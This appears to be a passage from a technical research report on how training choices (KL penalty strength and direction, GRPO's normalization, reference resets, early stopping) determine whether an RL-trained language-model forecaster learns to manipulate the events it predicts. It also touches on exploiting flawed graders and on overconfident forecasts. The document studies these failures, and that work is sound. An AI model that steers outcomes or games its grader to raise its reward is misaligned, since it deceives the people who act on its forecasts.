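As β falls, the forecaster changes fairly quickly from mostly honest to mostly manipulative. With b = 1%, the manipulative share rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.063 to 0.022. Keeping the share close to its original rate takes a much stronger penalty than keeping it below half. To hold it below 2%, β would have to be at least 0.21.

Under the Brier score, the gain Δ over a forecast at a fixed point can never exceed 0.25, whatever the event, because such a forecast averages at least −0.25 and no forecast averages more than zero. With a base rate b of 1%, any β above 0.054 keeps manipulation in the minority, however much influence the forecaster has. This is reassuring only if developers use such values. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a gain of 0.005 is enough to make manipulation with a 1% base rate the majority. A gain of 0.15 would do so for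 any base rate above about 10⁻⁶⁵.

Without a penalty, there is no such balance. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model how GRPO changes the share of bad solutions when the grader makes mistakes. The bad share falls toward zero if the grader passes good solutions more often than bad ones, and rises toward one if it passes bad ones more often. The size of the difference between the pass rates affects only how fast the share moves. They found both outcomes when they trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted grades. With a KL penalty, the size of the gain also determines where the share ends up.

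### Gains that differ between outputs

Manipulative forecasts don't all gain the same amount. In the worked example a report p earns 0.6(p − 0.5)² more than the honest 50%, so 70% gains 0.024 and 100% gains 0.15. The share formula still holds if honest outputs all earn the same and we replace E by an average:

Ē = the average of exp(Δ(y)/β) over the reference policy's manipulative outputs y.

If honest outputs differ in reward too, we divide by the corresponding average over them.

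Suppose the reference policy manipulates 1% of the time, and nine in ten of its manipulative reports give a probability of 70% while the rest give 100%. The average gain is 0.037. At β = 0.02, the original formula predicts from this average that 6% of forecasts will be manipulative. The correct calculation gives Ē ≈ 184 and a share of 65%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare reports of 100%. An estimate of Δ from typical manipulative outputs can therefore be far too low.

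We can also express Ē as an effective gain, β ln Ē. By the identity that Dymetman uses to derive the regularized optimum, this is the highest value that any mix of manipulative outputs can achieve for its average gain minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy's mix of those outputs. The effective gain approaches the reference mix's average gain as the penalty strengthens and the largest gain as it weakens. In this example it is 0.047 at β = 0.1, 0.104 at β = 0.02 and 0.127 at β = 0.01.

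The penalty therefore affects the kind of manipulation as well as its amount. At β = 0.1, 72% of the manipulative reports are mild ones of 70%, because the starting model gave those a higher probability. At β = 0.02, 98% of the manipulative reports are reports of 100%. Someone who looks only for the highest-scoring manipulation would miss most of the manipulation at β = 0.1.

### What manipulation looks like under a penalty

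An unregularized optimum with a single best report gives that report every time, so a few tests would reveal any manipulation. A regularized forecaster manipulates at random, so testing can easily miss it when the rate is low. Even so, at a rate of 4.3% per forecast, the chance of at least one manipulative forecast in 100 is about 99%, if the forecasts are independent. For the starting model, with a rate of 1%, the chance is 63%. When a single false alarm can cause a bank run, the number of forecasts may matter more than the rate of manipulation.

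These figures assume the system samples its forecasts. If it always gives its most probable answer, a 30% share becomes zero, a 95% share becomes 100%, and the crossover becomes a sharp threshold.

Real forecasts also aren't clearly labeled as manipulation or error. Suppose the reference policy's reports in the worked example form a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Multiplying that curve by exp(0.6(p − 0.5)²/β) gives a wider bell curve, with a standard deviation of 11 points at β = 0.1 and 16 at β = 0.02. Nobody could tell whether a particular report of 65% was manipulation or error, although training has made such reports more common because of their effect on the event. Below β = 0.012, reports near 50% become the least common and reports near 0% and 100% the most common.

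The penalty also distorts forecasts that influence nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regularizing the score because a regularized scoring rule is no longer proper. For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance that no forecast can change, and the reference policy reports 50% nine times in ten and 70% otherwise. Reporting 70% instead of 50% raises the expected score by 0.2² = 0.04. At β = 0.1, the optimal regularized policy reports 70% only 14% of the time.

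Lowering β makes the model more likely to correct this error, but it favors manipulation more. The accurate report becomes the majority once β falls below 0.018, by which point a manipulative report with b = 1% and Δ = 0.15 has reached 97%. A penalty suppresses small gains and allows large ones, and a forecaster with enough influence can gain more by making the event predictable than by correcting an ordinary error. Correcting a 5-point error gains only 0.0025, so a developer who wants the model to learn such refinements needs a β near 0.001, which hardly restrains steering.

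### Influence through retraining

So far, each forecast has changed the event that determines its own reward. Policy-gradient methods reward steering the event in this setting, because they compare the scores that different reports actually received. Language-model forecasters such as those in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* learn by a variant of GRPO, which is a policy-gradient method.

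Other training methods do not reward manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues consider training that adjusts the reported number directly to improve its score while treating the outcome as fixed. In the worked example, a report of 60% gives the event a 58% chance. With that 58% held fixed, a slightly lower report would score better, so the update moves the forecast toward 50%. A policy gradient using the same scoring rule also accounts for how the report changes the event's probability, and it moves the forecast up.

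Retraining can also remove the reward for steering, even with policy gradients. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which developers optimize a model, deploying it changes the world, and they optimize again on the new data. If the training questions are already resolved, the model can influence only the data used to train its successor. The gain from steering within each round is then zero, so E is 1 and training leaves the share at b for any β.

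If this loop converges, it ends at a performatively stable policy, meaning one that scores best in the world its own deployment produces. A performatively optimal policy is the one that scores best when each policy is scored in the world it would produce. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. In the worked example, a model that starts at 90% and retrains without a penalty moves to 82%, then 76%, and reaches 54% after ten rounds.

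A stable forecast is accurate, but it may still be harmful. In the bank example, repeatedly applying the response curve moves a forecast that starts slightly above 60% up to 90%, and one that starts slightly below 60% down to 10%. The bank can fail even if every update is honest and the model is never rewarded for steering. A score-maximizer would instead compare the two endpoints and choose the one with the higher score, regardless of where it started.

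*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends these ideas to policies that act over many steps, where deploying a policy changes both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions. It illustrates the difference between stable and optimal policies with two actions, a and b. When the policy chooses a with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − εθ for a and 0.5 + εθ for b. Always choosing b is stable and gives an expected reward of 0.5. The optimal policy chooses a with probability 1/4 and gives an expected reward of 0.5 + ε/8, because sometimes choosing a raises the reward for b. Retraining that treats the environment as fixed does not find this policy, since the reward for b is at least as high as the reward for a in every round.

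Regularization has a different job in their work, which is to make repeated retraining converge. They penalize the squared frequencies with which the policy visits each state and takes each action, and they prove convergence to a stable policy if the penalty strength λ satisfies

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

Here S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the policy, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The condition is very demanding. With a single state, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and fixed transitions, λ would have to exceed 2,400. In practice a much smaller λ can be enough. Mandal and colleagues tested a grid world in which one agent steers a shared character and others can override it. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the other agents reacted very abruptly to changes in the policy,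 but it converged when they reacted more smoothly. With the abruptness of their reactions held fixed, retraining converged only for large enough λ, and faster as λ grew.

So in this setting a strong regularizer helps to reach a policy that does not exploit its influence, but the effect also depends on the algorithm. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, use an entropy bonus to reach the opposite kind of policy. Their algorithm estimates how total reward changes when the policy and the environment's reaction change together. When the bonus is strong enough relative to that reaction, any policy that shows no further improvement under this estimate is performatively optimal for the regularized objective. They regard this as the desired result and stable policies as a compromise, which makes sense for a recommender or vehicle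 whose designers have specified what they want. But for a forecaster rewarded for accuracy, the performatively optimal policy exploits its influence on the outcome.

Developers can also bring the incentive back without changing the training algorithm. Suppose they train several forecasters on settled outcomes, deploy them all, and keep the one with the best live score. Training does not reward steering, but this selection does, as the outer loop did in the prediction problem of Krueger and colleagues. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a search over training settings that evaluates each one by its accumulated score. The KL penalty does not apply to the selection, so if one forecaster reports 100% where the others report 50%, and the event responds as in the worked example, that forecaster will usually win however large β was during training.

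## Adjusting the target for the training recipe in use

The manipulation rates in the worked example assume that the reward is unscaled, the penalty is β times KL(π, π0), the code computes the penalty's gradient correctly, and π0 stays fixed. Many published recipes break at least one of these assumptions, which can change the predicted rate from a few in a million to a third or more.

The reward scale is the easiest to check. If a developer writes forecasts as percentages and squares the error, β = 1,000 is equivalent to β = 0.1 with ordinary Brier scores. The other adjustments require checking the loss function and sometimes the code.

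### What the code penalizes

Training changes the KL divergence by changing each output's log-ratio, log(π(y)/π0(y)), and by changing how often the policy samples each output. Many programs estimate the divergence from samples, add the estimate to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) and differentiate it automatically. The resulting gradient includes the effect of the change in the log-ratios but not the effect of the change in sampling.

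Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the consequences for three common estimates of the divergence. The simplest is the log-ratio, whose gradient averages to zero because probabilities must add up to one. Adding it to the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, whatever the value of β. GRPO uses the log-ratio plus π0(y)/π(y) − 1. The added part averages to zero and makes the estimate less noisy, but the gradient of the whole expression averages to that of KL(π0, π), which has the arguments reversed. The third estimate, half the square of the log-ratio, is a biased estimate of the divergence but has the correct gradient.

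GRPO's penalty is therefore a side effect of the term added to reduce noise in the divergence estimate. Tang and Munos point out that multiplying this term by any number would leave the estimate unbiased but would multiply the strength of the penalty by the same number.

A developer can instead subtract the estimate from the reward. The policy gradient then accounts for the change in sampling but misses the change in the log-ratios. The missing part averages zero for the plain log-ratio, so this placement gives exactly the intended penalty. Shah and colleagues compared the placements by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics. Putting the log-ratio in the reward gave stable training and the best final scores. Putting it in the loss had the same effect as no penalty in some runs and made training unstable in others. GRPO's estimate was stable in the loss, but in the reward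 it caused partial or complete collapse at every β they tried.

The collapse plausibly happens because GRPO's estimate is positive whenever an output's probability is above or below its probability under π0. An output that has become rarer than under π0 therefore loses reward, which makes it rarer still and increases the penalty. The plain log-ratio is negative for such an output, so subtracting it raises the reward and makes the output more likely again.

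Language models write one token, or word fragment, at a time. Most code penalizes each token separately, and Tang and Munos show that this ignores how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. For example, if a forecasting model's opening sentence commits it to an extreme number that π0 would rarely give, the penalty applies when the model writes the number but doesn't discourage the opening sentence.

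Tang and Munos call KL(π0, π) the "reverse" divergence, while Shah and colleagues use that word for KL(π, π0), so the name alone doesn't show which direction a recipe uses. The reader has to check which policy supplies the samples and which one the code differentiates.

### Why the direction matters for rare behavior

For the opposite penalty, KL(π0, π), the optimum is βπ0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), as GX-Chen and colleagues derived. If there are only two reports, an honest one and a manipulative one with base rate b and gain Δ, this implies that the manipulative share s satisfies

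β(s − b) = Δ s(1 − s).

With Δ = 0.15, as in the worked example, the two directions give these shares:

| β | Direction | b = 10% | b = 1% | b = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | usual | 11% | 1.2% | 0.0001% |
| | opposite | 12% | 1.2% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | usual | 33% | 4.3% | 0.0004% |
| | opposite | 47% | 35% | 33% |
| 0.04 | usual | 83% | 30% | 0.004% |
| | opposite | 77% | 74% | 73% |
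| 0.02 | usual | 99.5% | 95% | 0.2% |
| | opposite | 88% | 87% | 87% |

Under the opposite penalty, KL(π0, π), the share of manipulative reports is at least 1 − β/Δ once β is smaller than Δ, however rare they were at the start. This is because the penalty averages over samples from the reference policy π0, which almost never include a rare report. Raising a one-in-a-million report to a third of all forecasts gives a divergence of 0.41 nats in this direction and 3.97 nats in the usual one. The opposite penalty does preserve some honesty at small β, because it becomes very large if the policy stops making a report that π0 makes often.

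These shares describe where training would settle if it sampled every report often enough, which may never happen for a one-in-a-million report.

In experiments on mathematics, the direction of the divergence made little difference when the policy stayed close to π0. Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001 and got about the same reward for the same divergence with GRPO's loss term as with the correct gradient. They suggest that the two divergences are nearly equal for small changes. When they trained the small model to match one with 70 billion parameters, which requires large changes, the correct gradient reduced the divergence, but GRPO's term reduced it only a little. Making a rare report common is a large change for that report, so the mathematics result is weak evidence that the direction doesn't matter for manipulation.

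Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both divergences in *ARMOR* while varying β from 0.001 to 1. A stronger penalty greatly reduced KL(π, π0) but reduced KL(π0, π) much less. They attribute this to penalizing the usual direction, KL(π, π0), which lets a policy drop solutions that π0 would have found. However, their main runs used GRPO's loss term, whose gradient should protect those solutions. It may have failed to do so because the protection depends on sampling the outputs that are disappearing. As an output becomes rarer, the few samples of it carry very large weights, and a finite run may contain no samples of it at all.

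### What GRPO converges to

GRPO also changes the reward. It gives each output an advantage, which is the output's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, look for stationary policies, meaning those that GRPO's updates would leave unchanged. Every output that such a policy produces satisfies

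π(y) = π0(y) / (1 − A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the average advantage of y when the rest of its group also comes from π. (Their general formula subtracts the average of A over the policy, which is zero because the advantages in each group add up to zero.)

This formula reweights π0 by 1/(1 − x) instead of eˣ. The two factors are close when x is small, but as x approaches 1, 1/(1 − x) grows without limit while eˣ approaches only about 2.7. As a result, no output's average advantage can reach β. The advantage also depends on the policy, because an output that is better than most others has a smaller advantage once the policy produces it in their place. The policy therefore appears on both sides of the formula, which has an explicit solution only in simple cases.

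Groups of two are one such case. The better output gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the margin, and a tie gives zero. Let γ be the probability that the manipulative report beats the honest one minus the probability that it loses. A manipulative report meets an honest one in a fraction 1 − s of its groups, so its average advantage is γ(1 − s). Putting this into the formula gives

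β(s − b) = γ s(1 − s),

which is the equation for the opposite KL direction with γ in place of Δ. Its solution is

s = ½ [1 − β/γ + √((1 − β/γ)² + 4bβ/γ)].

If rewards are deterministic, the better output always wins and γ is 1. Vojnovic and Yun mention β = 0.04 as the default in a popular training library. At that value, an output with a base rate of 1% rises to 96%, whether its reward is higher by 0.15 or 0.0001. Under the exponential formula, a gap of 0.0001 would leave it at 1%.

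With large groups, the size of the reward gap also has no effect, because the reward difference and the standard deviation are both proportional to it. If there are two answers and luck plays no part, the better one gets at least 1/(1 + β²) of the probability, or 99.8% at β = 0.04. Vojnovic and Yun describe dividing by the standard deviation as replacing β with βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of rewards under the current policy. As the policy concentrates on one answer, σ falls and so does the effective penalty.

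Suppose each report in the worked example is scored against its own outcome. A report of 100% then beats one of 50% whenever the event happens, which is 90% of the time, so γ is 0.8. With b = 1% and β = 0.1, GRPO with groups of two converges to 88% manipulation, compared with 4.3% for the standard target. A developer who applied the exponential formula to this recipe with β = 0.1 would underestimate the rate by a factor of 20.

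Vojnovic and Yun's analysis treats a whole answer as one choice and ignores clipping, which limits how much each update can change the policy. Token-by-token penalties make the formula approximate for language models. They also give two changes that together restore the exponential target: correcting the gradient of the KL term, and subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the spread.

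### Resetting the reference policy

Some recipes replace π0 during training with a copy of the current policy. Suppose each round of training reaches its regularized optimum before the reset. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), and the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again. After n rounds the policy is proportional to

π0(y) exp(n r(y)/β),

which is the target for a single round with penalty β/n. In the worked example with b = 1% and β = 0.1, manipulation rises from 4.3% after one round to 17% after two, 48% after three and 95% after five. If the resets continue, the policy approaches the unregularized optimum among the outputs that π0 can produce, so the penalty limits only how fast it moves.

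Developers have good reasons to reset the reference model during training. In their *ARMOR* experiments, Huang and colleagues set the reference to the best model found so far, because a penalty toward the original model made performance deteriorate quickly. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty, as one would expect if the resets gradually cancel the penalty.

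An entropy bonus changes the endpoint. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes a recipe that resets the reference at the start of each outer iteration, with an initial KL penalty of 0.005 and an entropy bonus of 0.001. For a KL penalty β and an entropy bonus η, each iteration run to its optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η), which is 5/6 here. After ten such iterations, the original model's probabilities would have an exponent of only 0.16. The endpoint is proportional to exp(r(y)/η), which depends on neither the original model π0 nor the KL penalty. Real iterations stop well short of their optimum, so the original model's influence fades more slowly than this, but the initial KL penalty is still almost no guide to where a long run is heading.

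### Overconfident forecasters

Dividing by the spread can also reward forecasters for exaggerating, even when they can't influence anything. In the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 90% has a worse average Brier reward than an honest 70%, but it scores better whenever the event happens. In groups of two, its average advantage against the honest forecast is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The proper scoring rule penalizes exaggeration through occasional large losses, but after the division a large loss counts no more than a small gain.

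Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this effect in training in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. Their reward was the log of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. In a synthetic test, questions belonged to 20 categories with different hidden probabilities, and a minimal model learned to choose a forecast between 1% and 99% for each category. GRPO drove the forecast to 1% for every category with a hidden probability below one half and to 99% for every category with one above. The calibration error (the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies) was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division by the spread.

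They then trained a four-billion-parameter language model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, and a KL coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent the difference. Yes/no accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

In larger groups the division keeps some information about margins, but it still favors exaggeration. When forecasts cluster above 50%, their scores differ more if the event doesn't happen than if it does. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the policy's updates more when the event doesn't happen. This imbalance grows as the forecasts become more extreme, and the policy moves further in the same direction.

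Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score but did not train with it. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports such training. Without extra safeguards, a model trained by standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduced the figure to 7.9%, although some answers then mixed languages or became gibberish.

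The training questions in that experiment were about past events, so the extreme forecasts can't have been a learned way of steering those events. Such forecasts might still steer events after deployment. If readers of the bank forecast respond to a published forecast of 100%, the effect on the bank is the same whether the model learned to give that number as manipulation or because of a flaw in GRPO.

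### A forecasting recipe without a penalty

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel et al., August 2026) describes a recipe that avoids most of these problems. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model, on 7,076 resolved news questions, using Dr. GRPO with no KL penalty. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward but doesn't divide by the spread.

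They made both choices to preserve the scoring rule's incentive for honesty. Dividing by the spread would make the scale of the reward depend on which forecasts were in the group, and a KL penalty would trade accuracy for closeness to the original model. Oesterheld and colleagues rejected regularized scores because of this second concern.

The researchers trained one model with each of five strictly proper scoring rules and tested them on 965 other questions. Two of the rules come from the beta family, which can concentrate the incentive in a chosen range of probabilities. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near one half. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

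| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the main comparison used one run per rule. When the researchers repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three seeds each, small differences in overall performance changed with the seed. The model trained with Beta(8,8) improved calibration least and gave the longest answers, about seven times the length of the shortest.

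The code also changed the rewards slightly by clipping forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring, so a model gained nothing by reporting 0.1% instead of 0.01%. The worst possible logarithmic score became about −6.9 instead of minus infinity, which reduced the penalty for extreme overconfidence.

The recipe has no KL or entropy penalty, so its target is the unregularized optimum, and only the limits of training would hold back profitable manipulation. These models could never profit from steering events, because the events were over before training began.

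### Whether a forecast can change its own reward

The choice of β, KL direction and normalization affects steering only if a forecast can change its reward during training, so it helps to check whether this is possible before working out a recipe's target.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes its training as "online", meaning that the model saw each question from Polymarket, a prediction market, once and in chronological order. The outcomes were already on record. In the 2026 experiment, a separate system determined each outcome from later news without seeing the forecast, so the forecast could not influence the grading either.

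The check has to cover every part of the reward. To prevent gibberish, the 2025 recipe added an automated scorer that read the model's answer and could give a bonus for the quality of its explanation. The model could tailor its answer to the scorer, so Δ may be positive for that part of the reward even though no answer could change a settled event such as a past election.

*FutureWorld* trains on future events, so unlike training on past events, it has no guarantee that every question will have an available outcome. At 20:00 each day, its agents forecast events whose outcomes are due the next day. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, scores the stored forecasts and updates the model. It discards questions whose outcomes are still unavailable, which were about 36% of the total over five days.

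However, the agents have little opportunity to steer events, because their only tool is a web search and the system stores their forecasts for later scoring. One sample question is about the next high temperature in Dallas, which no forecast can change. The experiments measured accuracy and calibration, not whether forecasts affected events. More broadly, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that published forecasts can influence markets, but find that existing evaluations do not yet establish such effects. Forecasts might therefore influence events during live training, but nobody has demonstrated this.

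If a live system did publish forecasts, the incentive would also depend on how training compares them. The gain of 0.15 in the worked example assumes that each report faces its own outcome, as it could in a simulator. FutureWorld samples four forecasts per question and scores all four against the same real outcome. Suppose it published one of the four at random, and three were 50% while one was 100%. In the worked example the event would then happen with probability

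¼ × 90% + ¾ × 50% = 60%.

When the event has a 60% probability, a report of 100% scores −0.40 on average and the honest reports score −0.25. Without division by the spread, training would discourage the manipulative report, because it scores badly when another report is published, which is usually the case. Reports of 100% score better than honest ones only if the event's probability exceeds 75%. Under these assumptions, training starts to favor them only when they already make up more than three quarters of the policy's forecasts.

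Dividing by the spread reverses this. A report of 100% beats one of 50% whenever the event happens, and the division makes wins and losses count equally. Training therefore favors the manipulative report once the event is more likely than not, which in this example it is even when manipulation is rare. FutureWorld cites the original GRPO, which includes the division, and lists no β among its training settings. If its forecasts became public and people acted on them, the division and the value of β would largely determine whether training rewarded manipulation.

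## Judging how close training comes to the target

The target, which is the regularized optimum, describes a trained policy only if training gets close to it. Training runs stop after a fixed number of updates, estimate gradients from samples, and adjust parameters that many outputs share. Any of these can leave the policy well short of the target. A policy that falls short often manipulates less than the formula for the target predicts. Under one idealized kind of training, stopping short has exactly the same effect as a stronger penalty.

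### Convergence with a penalty

The cleanest results are for tabular softmax policies, which have a separate adjustable score, called a logit, for every output in every situation. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyzes policy gradient on these policies with exact gradients, which average over all possible outputs instead of a sample. It also assumes that training can start in any situation.

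With an entropy bonus of fixed strength, the gap between the objective and its maximum provably shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Ct), where t counts updates and C is a positive constant. At this rate, called linear convergence, each tenfold reduction in the gap takes about the same number of further updates. Without the bonus, the gap to the best reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, and for step sizes up to 1 it provably cannot shrink faster. Each tenfold reduction then multiplies the total number of updates by ten.

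The reason lies in the gradient. In a one-step problem, the gradient for an output's logit is

π(y) × (r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. As the policy approaches the unregularized optimum, bad outputs become rare and the best output is hardly better than average, so the whole gradient fades. Near the end, its size is proportional to the remaining gap G. Progress per update is proportional to the square of the gradient, so G falls at a rate proportional to G², which gives 1/t. An entropy bonus prevents this, because its target gives every output some probability. The gradient is then at least proportional to √G, so G falls at a rate proportional to G itself, and that is exponential decay.

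The constant can still be tiny. In the one-step case, the exponent in the guarantee is 2βηc per update, where the step size η is at most 1/β and c is a lower bound on the probability of every output during training. With K possible outputs, c is at most 1/K, so the exponent is at most 2/K. For a choice among 50,000 tokens, it takes at least 25,000 updates to guarantee that the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.7. For a choice among all possible texts, the guarantee has no practical value. The theorem shows that training eventually reaches the target, but a real run may end long before then.

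*Beyond Exact Gradients* (Ding, Zhang and Lavaei, 2021) extends the analysis to gradients estimated from samples. An entropy bonus in effect adds −β log π(y) to the reward. This term grows without limit as an output becomes rarer, but the paper shows that the variance of its gradient estimates stays bounded. The objective also flattens out far from the optimum, where a noisy update can leave the policy stuck. The algorithm therefore starts with large batches and switches to small ones near the optimum, where the objective curves more sharply. It gets within ε of the optimum using on the order of 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

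Both results are for tabular policies. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, May 2026) proves linear convergence for log-linear policies, in which each output's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and all outputs share the same weights. The proof again assumes exact gradients, and it treats training as a continuous flow instead of separate updates. The tabular proof keeps every probability above zero by treating each situation separately, which is impossible when one weight affects the whole distribution. Chen and colleagues show instead that, for suitable features, the KL penalty grows without limit as the weights grow, so the weights stay bounded.

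This theorem assumes that the features can express the value of every action exactly, up to a constant for each situation. It also assumes that the outputs that maximize a weighted sum of the features together have zero probability under the reference distribution. A finite set of outputs cannot meet the second assumption, because at least one output attains the maximum and has positive probability. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary and learns its own features, so neither this theorem nor the tabular ones covers it.

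### What the penalty costs in reward

A policy that reaches the regularized optimum earns less than the best possible reward. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) shows that the shortfall is at most β times the KL divergence of the closest optimal policy from π0. This holds because the regularized optimum has the highest penalized reward, so its reward before the penalty falls short of the best by at most the penalty on that optimal policy. If only one output is best and its base rate is b, the limit is β ln(1/b).

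Papers on optimization call this loss the regularization error and try to reduce it. For the forecaster in the worked example, with b = 1% and Δ = 0.15, the "error" is the profit from manipulation that the policy gives up, which is 0.15 times the honest share:

| β | Upper limit on the loss | Actual loss | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 96% |
| 0.02 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.000005 | 0.003% |

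The limit on the loss shrinks in proportion to β, but the actual loss shrinks exponentially in 1/β. A developer who lowers β from 0.02 to 0.01 halves the limit and removes nearly all of the policy's remaining honesty.

### Stopping time as a penalty

When a recipe has no explicit penalty, how close a run gets to the unregularized optimum depends on the run's length. For one training method, we can calculate this exactly.

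The method is natural policy gradient. An ordinary gradient step is the steepest improvement for a given change in the parameters, while a natural gradient step is the steepest improvement for a given change in the policy's probabilities. In a one-step problem, with very small steps, the log-probability of each output changes at the rate

r(y) − r̄.

For two outputs, r̄ cancels, and the log of their probability ratio grows at the constant rate r(y1) − r(y2). After a time t the policy is therefore

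π_t(y) = π0(y) exp(t r(y)) / Z,

with Z again making the probabilities sum to one. This is the regularized optimum with β = 1/t. Time here means the number of updates multiplied by the step size, so 100 updates of size 0.1 correspond to β = 0.1.

Müller and Cayci prove that the same correspondence holds when a policy acts over many steps. At every time t, the flow that starts from π0 is at the policy that maximizes reward minus 1/t times the KL divergence, averaged over the situations the policy visits. They call this the central path property, after a similar result in linear programming. The theorem assumes a tabular policy, exact gradients, a starting policy that gives every action some probability, and a chance of visiting every situation.

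With a base rate of b = 1% and Δ = 0.15, the manipulative share passes 10% at t = 16, one half at t = ln(99)/0.15, or about 31, and 90% at t = 45. With a base rate of one in a million, it still reaches one half at t = 92, so a low base rate gives little protection, as with an explicit penalty.

Many runs combine a penalty with a limited number of updates. Under natural policy gradient with penalty strength β, the log-ratio of two outputs moves toward its final value exponentially, and after time t the policy equals the regularized optimum for an effective penalty of

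β / (1 − e^(−βt)).

This is close to 1/t early in training and close to β late. At β = 0.02, manipulation with b = 1% becomes the majority at t = 47 instead of 31, and eventually approaches 95%. At β = 0.001, the penalty delays the crossing only from 30.6 to 31.1, so nearly all the honesty in a run of that length comes from stopping early.

Müller and Cayci also bound the loss, which is how far the reward is below its maximum at time t. Let g be the smallest amount by which a suboptimal action falls short of the best one. The loss is at most a constant times t^c × e^(−gt), where c equals ln(1/b) in the one-step example, and at least a similar expression with a different power of t. The exponential rate is therefore exactly right, but the other factors are very loose, so the exact formula is the better guide in a one-step problem. In the worked example, the forecaster can lose at most 0.15,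 and the upper bound falls below that only at t = 166, although the exact formula gives 95% manipulation at t = 50.

This exponential convergence needs no entropy bonus, so the speed-up that Mei and colleagues found is specific to plain gradients.

As t grows without limit, the policy converges to the optimal policy closest to π0 in KL(π, π0). In a one-step problem, a vanishing penalty leads to the same policy, so the earlier model with the flawed grader would again end with 95% honest passes and 5% exploits.

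### Plain gradients, shared parameters and clipping

Ordinary policy gradient lacks this exact correspondence. Its update to an output's logit contains the factor π(y), which the natural gradient removes, so rare outputs gain much more slowly. For the two-report forecaster, the times at which manipulation reaches one half are:

| Base rate | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 | 361 |
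| One in a million | 92 | 3.3 million |

The two columns measure time on different scales, so times can be compared only within a column. Making manipulation 10,000 times rarer triples the time under the natural gradient and multiplies it by about 9,000 under the plain gradient. With a plain gradient and a tabular policy, rarity therefore protects strongly against manipulation in a run of limited length, although it does not change the final target.

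With three or more outputs, plain gradient training differs from the central path in route as well as speed. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the actions' probabilities start at 5%, 1% and 94%, plain gradient training is close to optimal after 100 updates. When they start at 1%, 5% and 94%, the policy first moves toward the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. At their step size of 0.4, that is a time of more than 2,800. On the central path from the same starting point, the best action overtakes the second-best at t = 16.

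A forecaster could take a similar detour through mild manipulation. In the earlier mix, the policy makes nine manipulative reports of 70% for every one of 100%. The 70% report gains much less, but because the policy makes it more often, a plain gradient at first raises its logit about 40% faster than that of the 100% report. If training stops early, the policy will contain relatively more mild manipulation than the central path predicts.

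Plain gradients also differ from the central path in favoring the more common of two equally rewarded outputs. Suppose again that a model starts with 19% honest passes and 1% exploits, and that each kind of output is a single choice. Both get the same reward, but the honest pass gets the larger update because it is more common, so its lead keeps growing. By the time the model passes 99% of the time, exploits make up about 0.3% of outputs, compared with 5% on the central path. If the exploit had started out more common, the same effect would have favored it.

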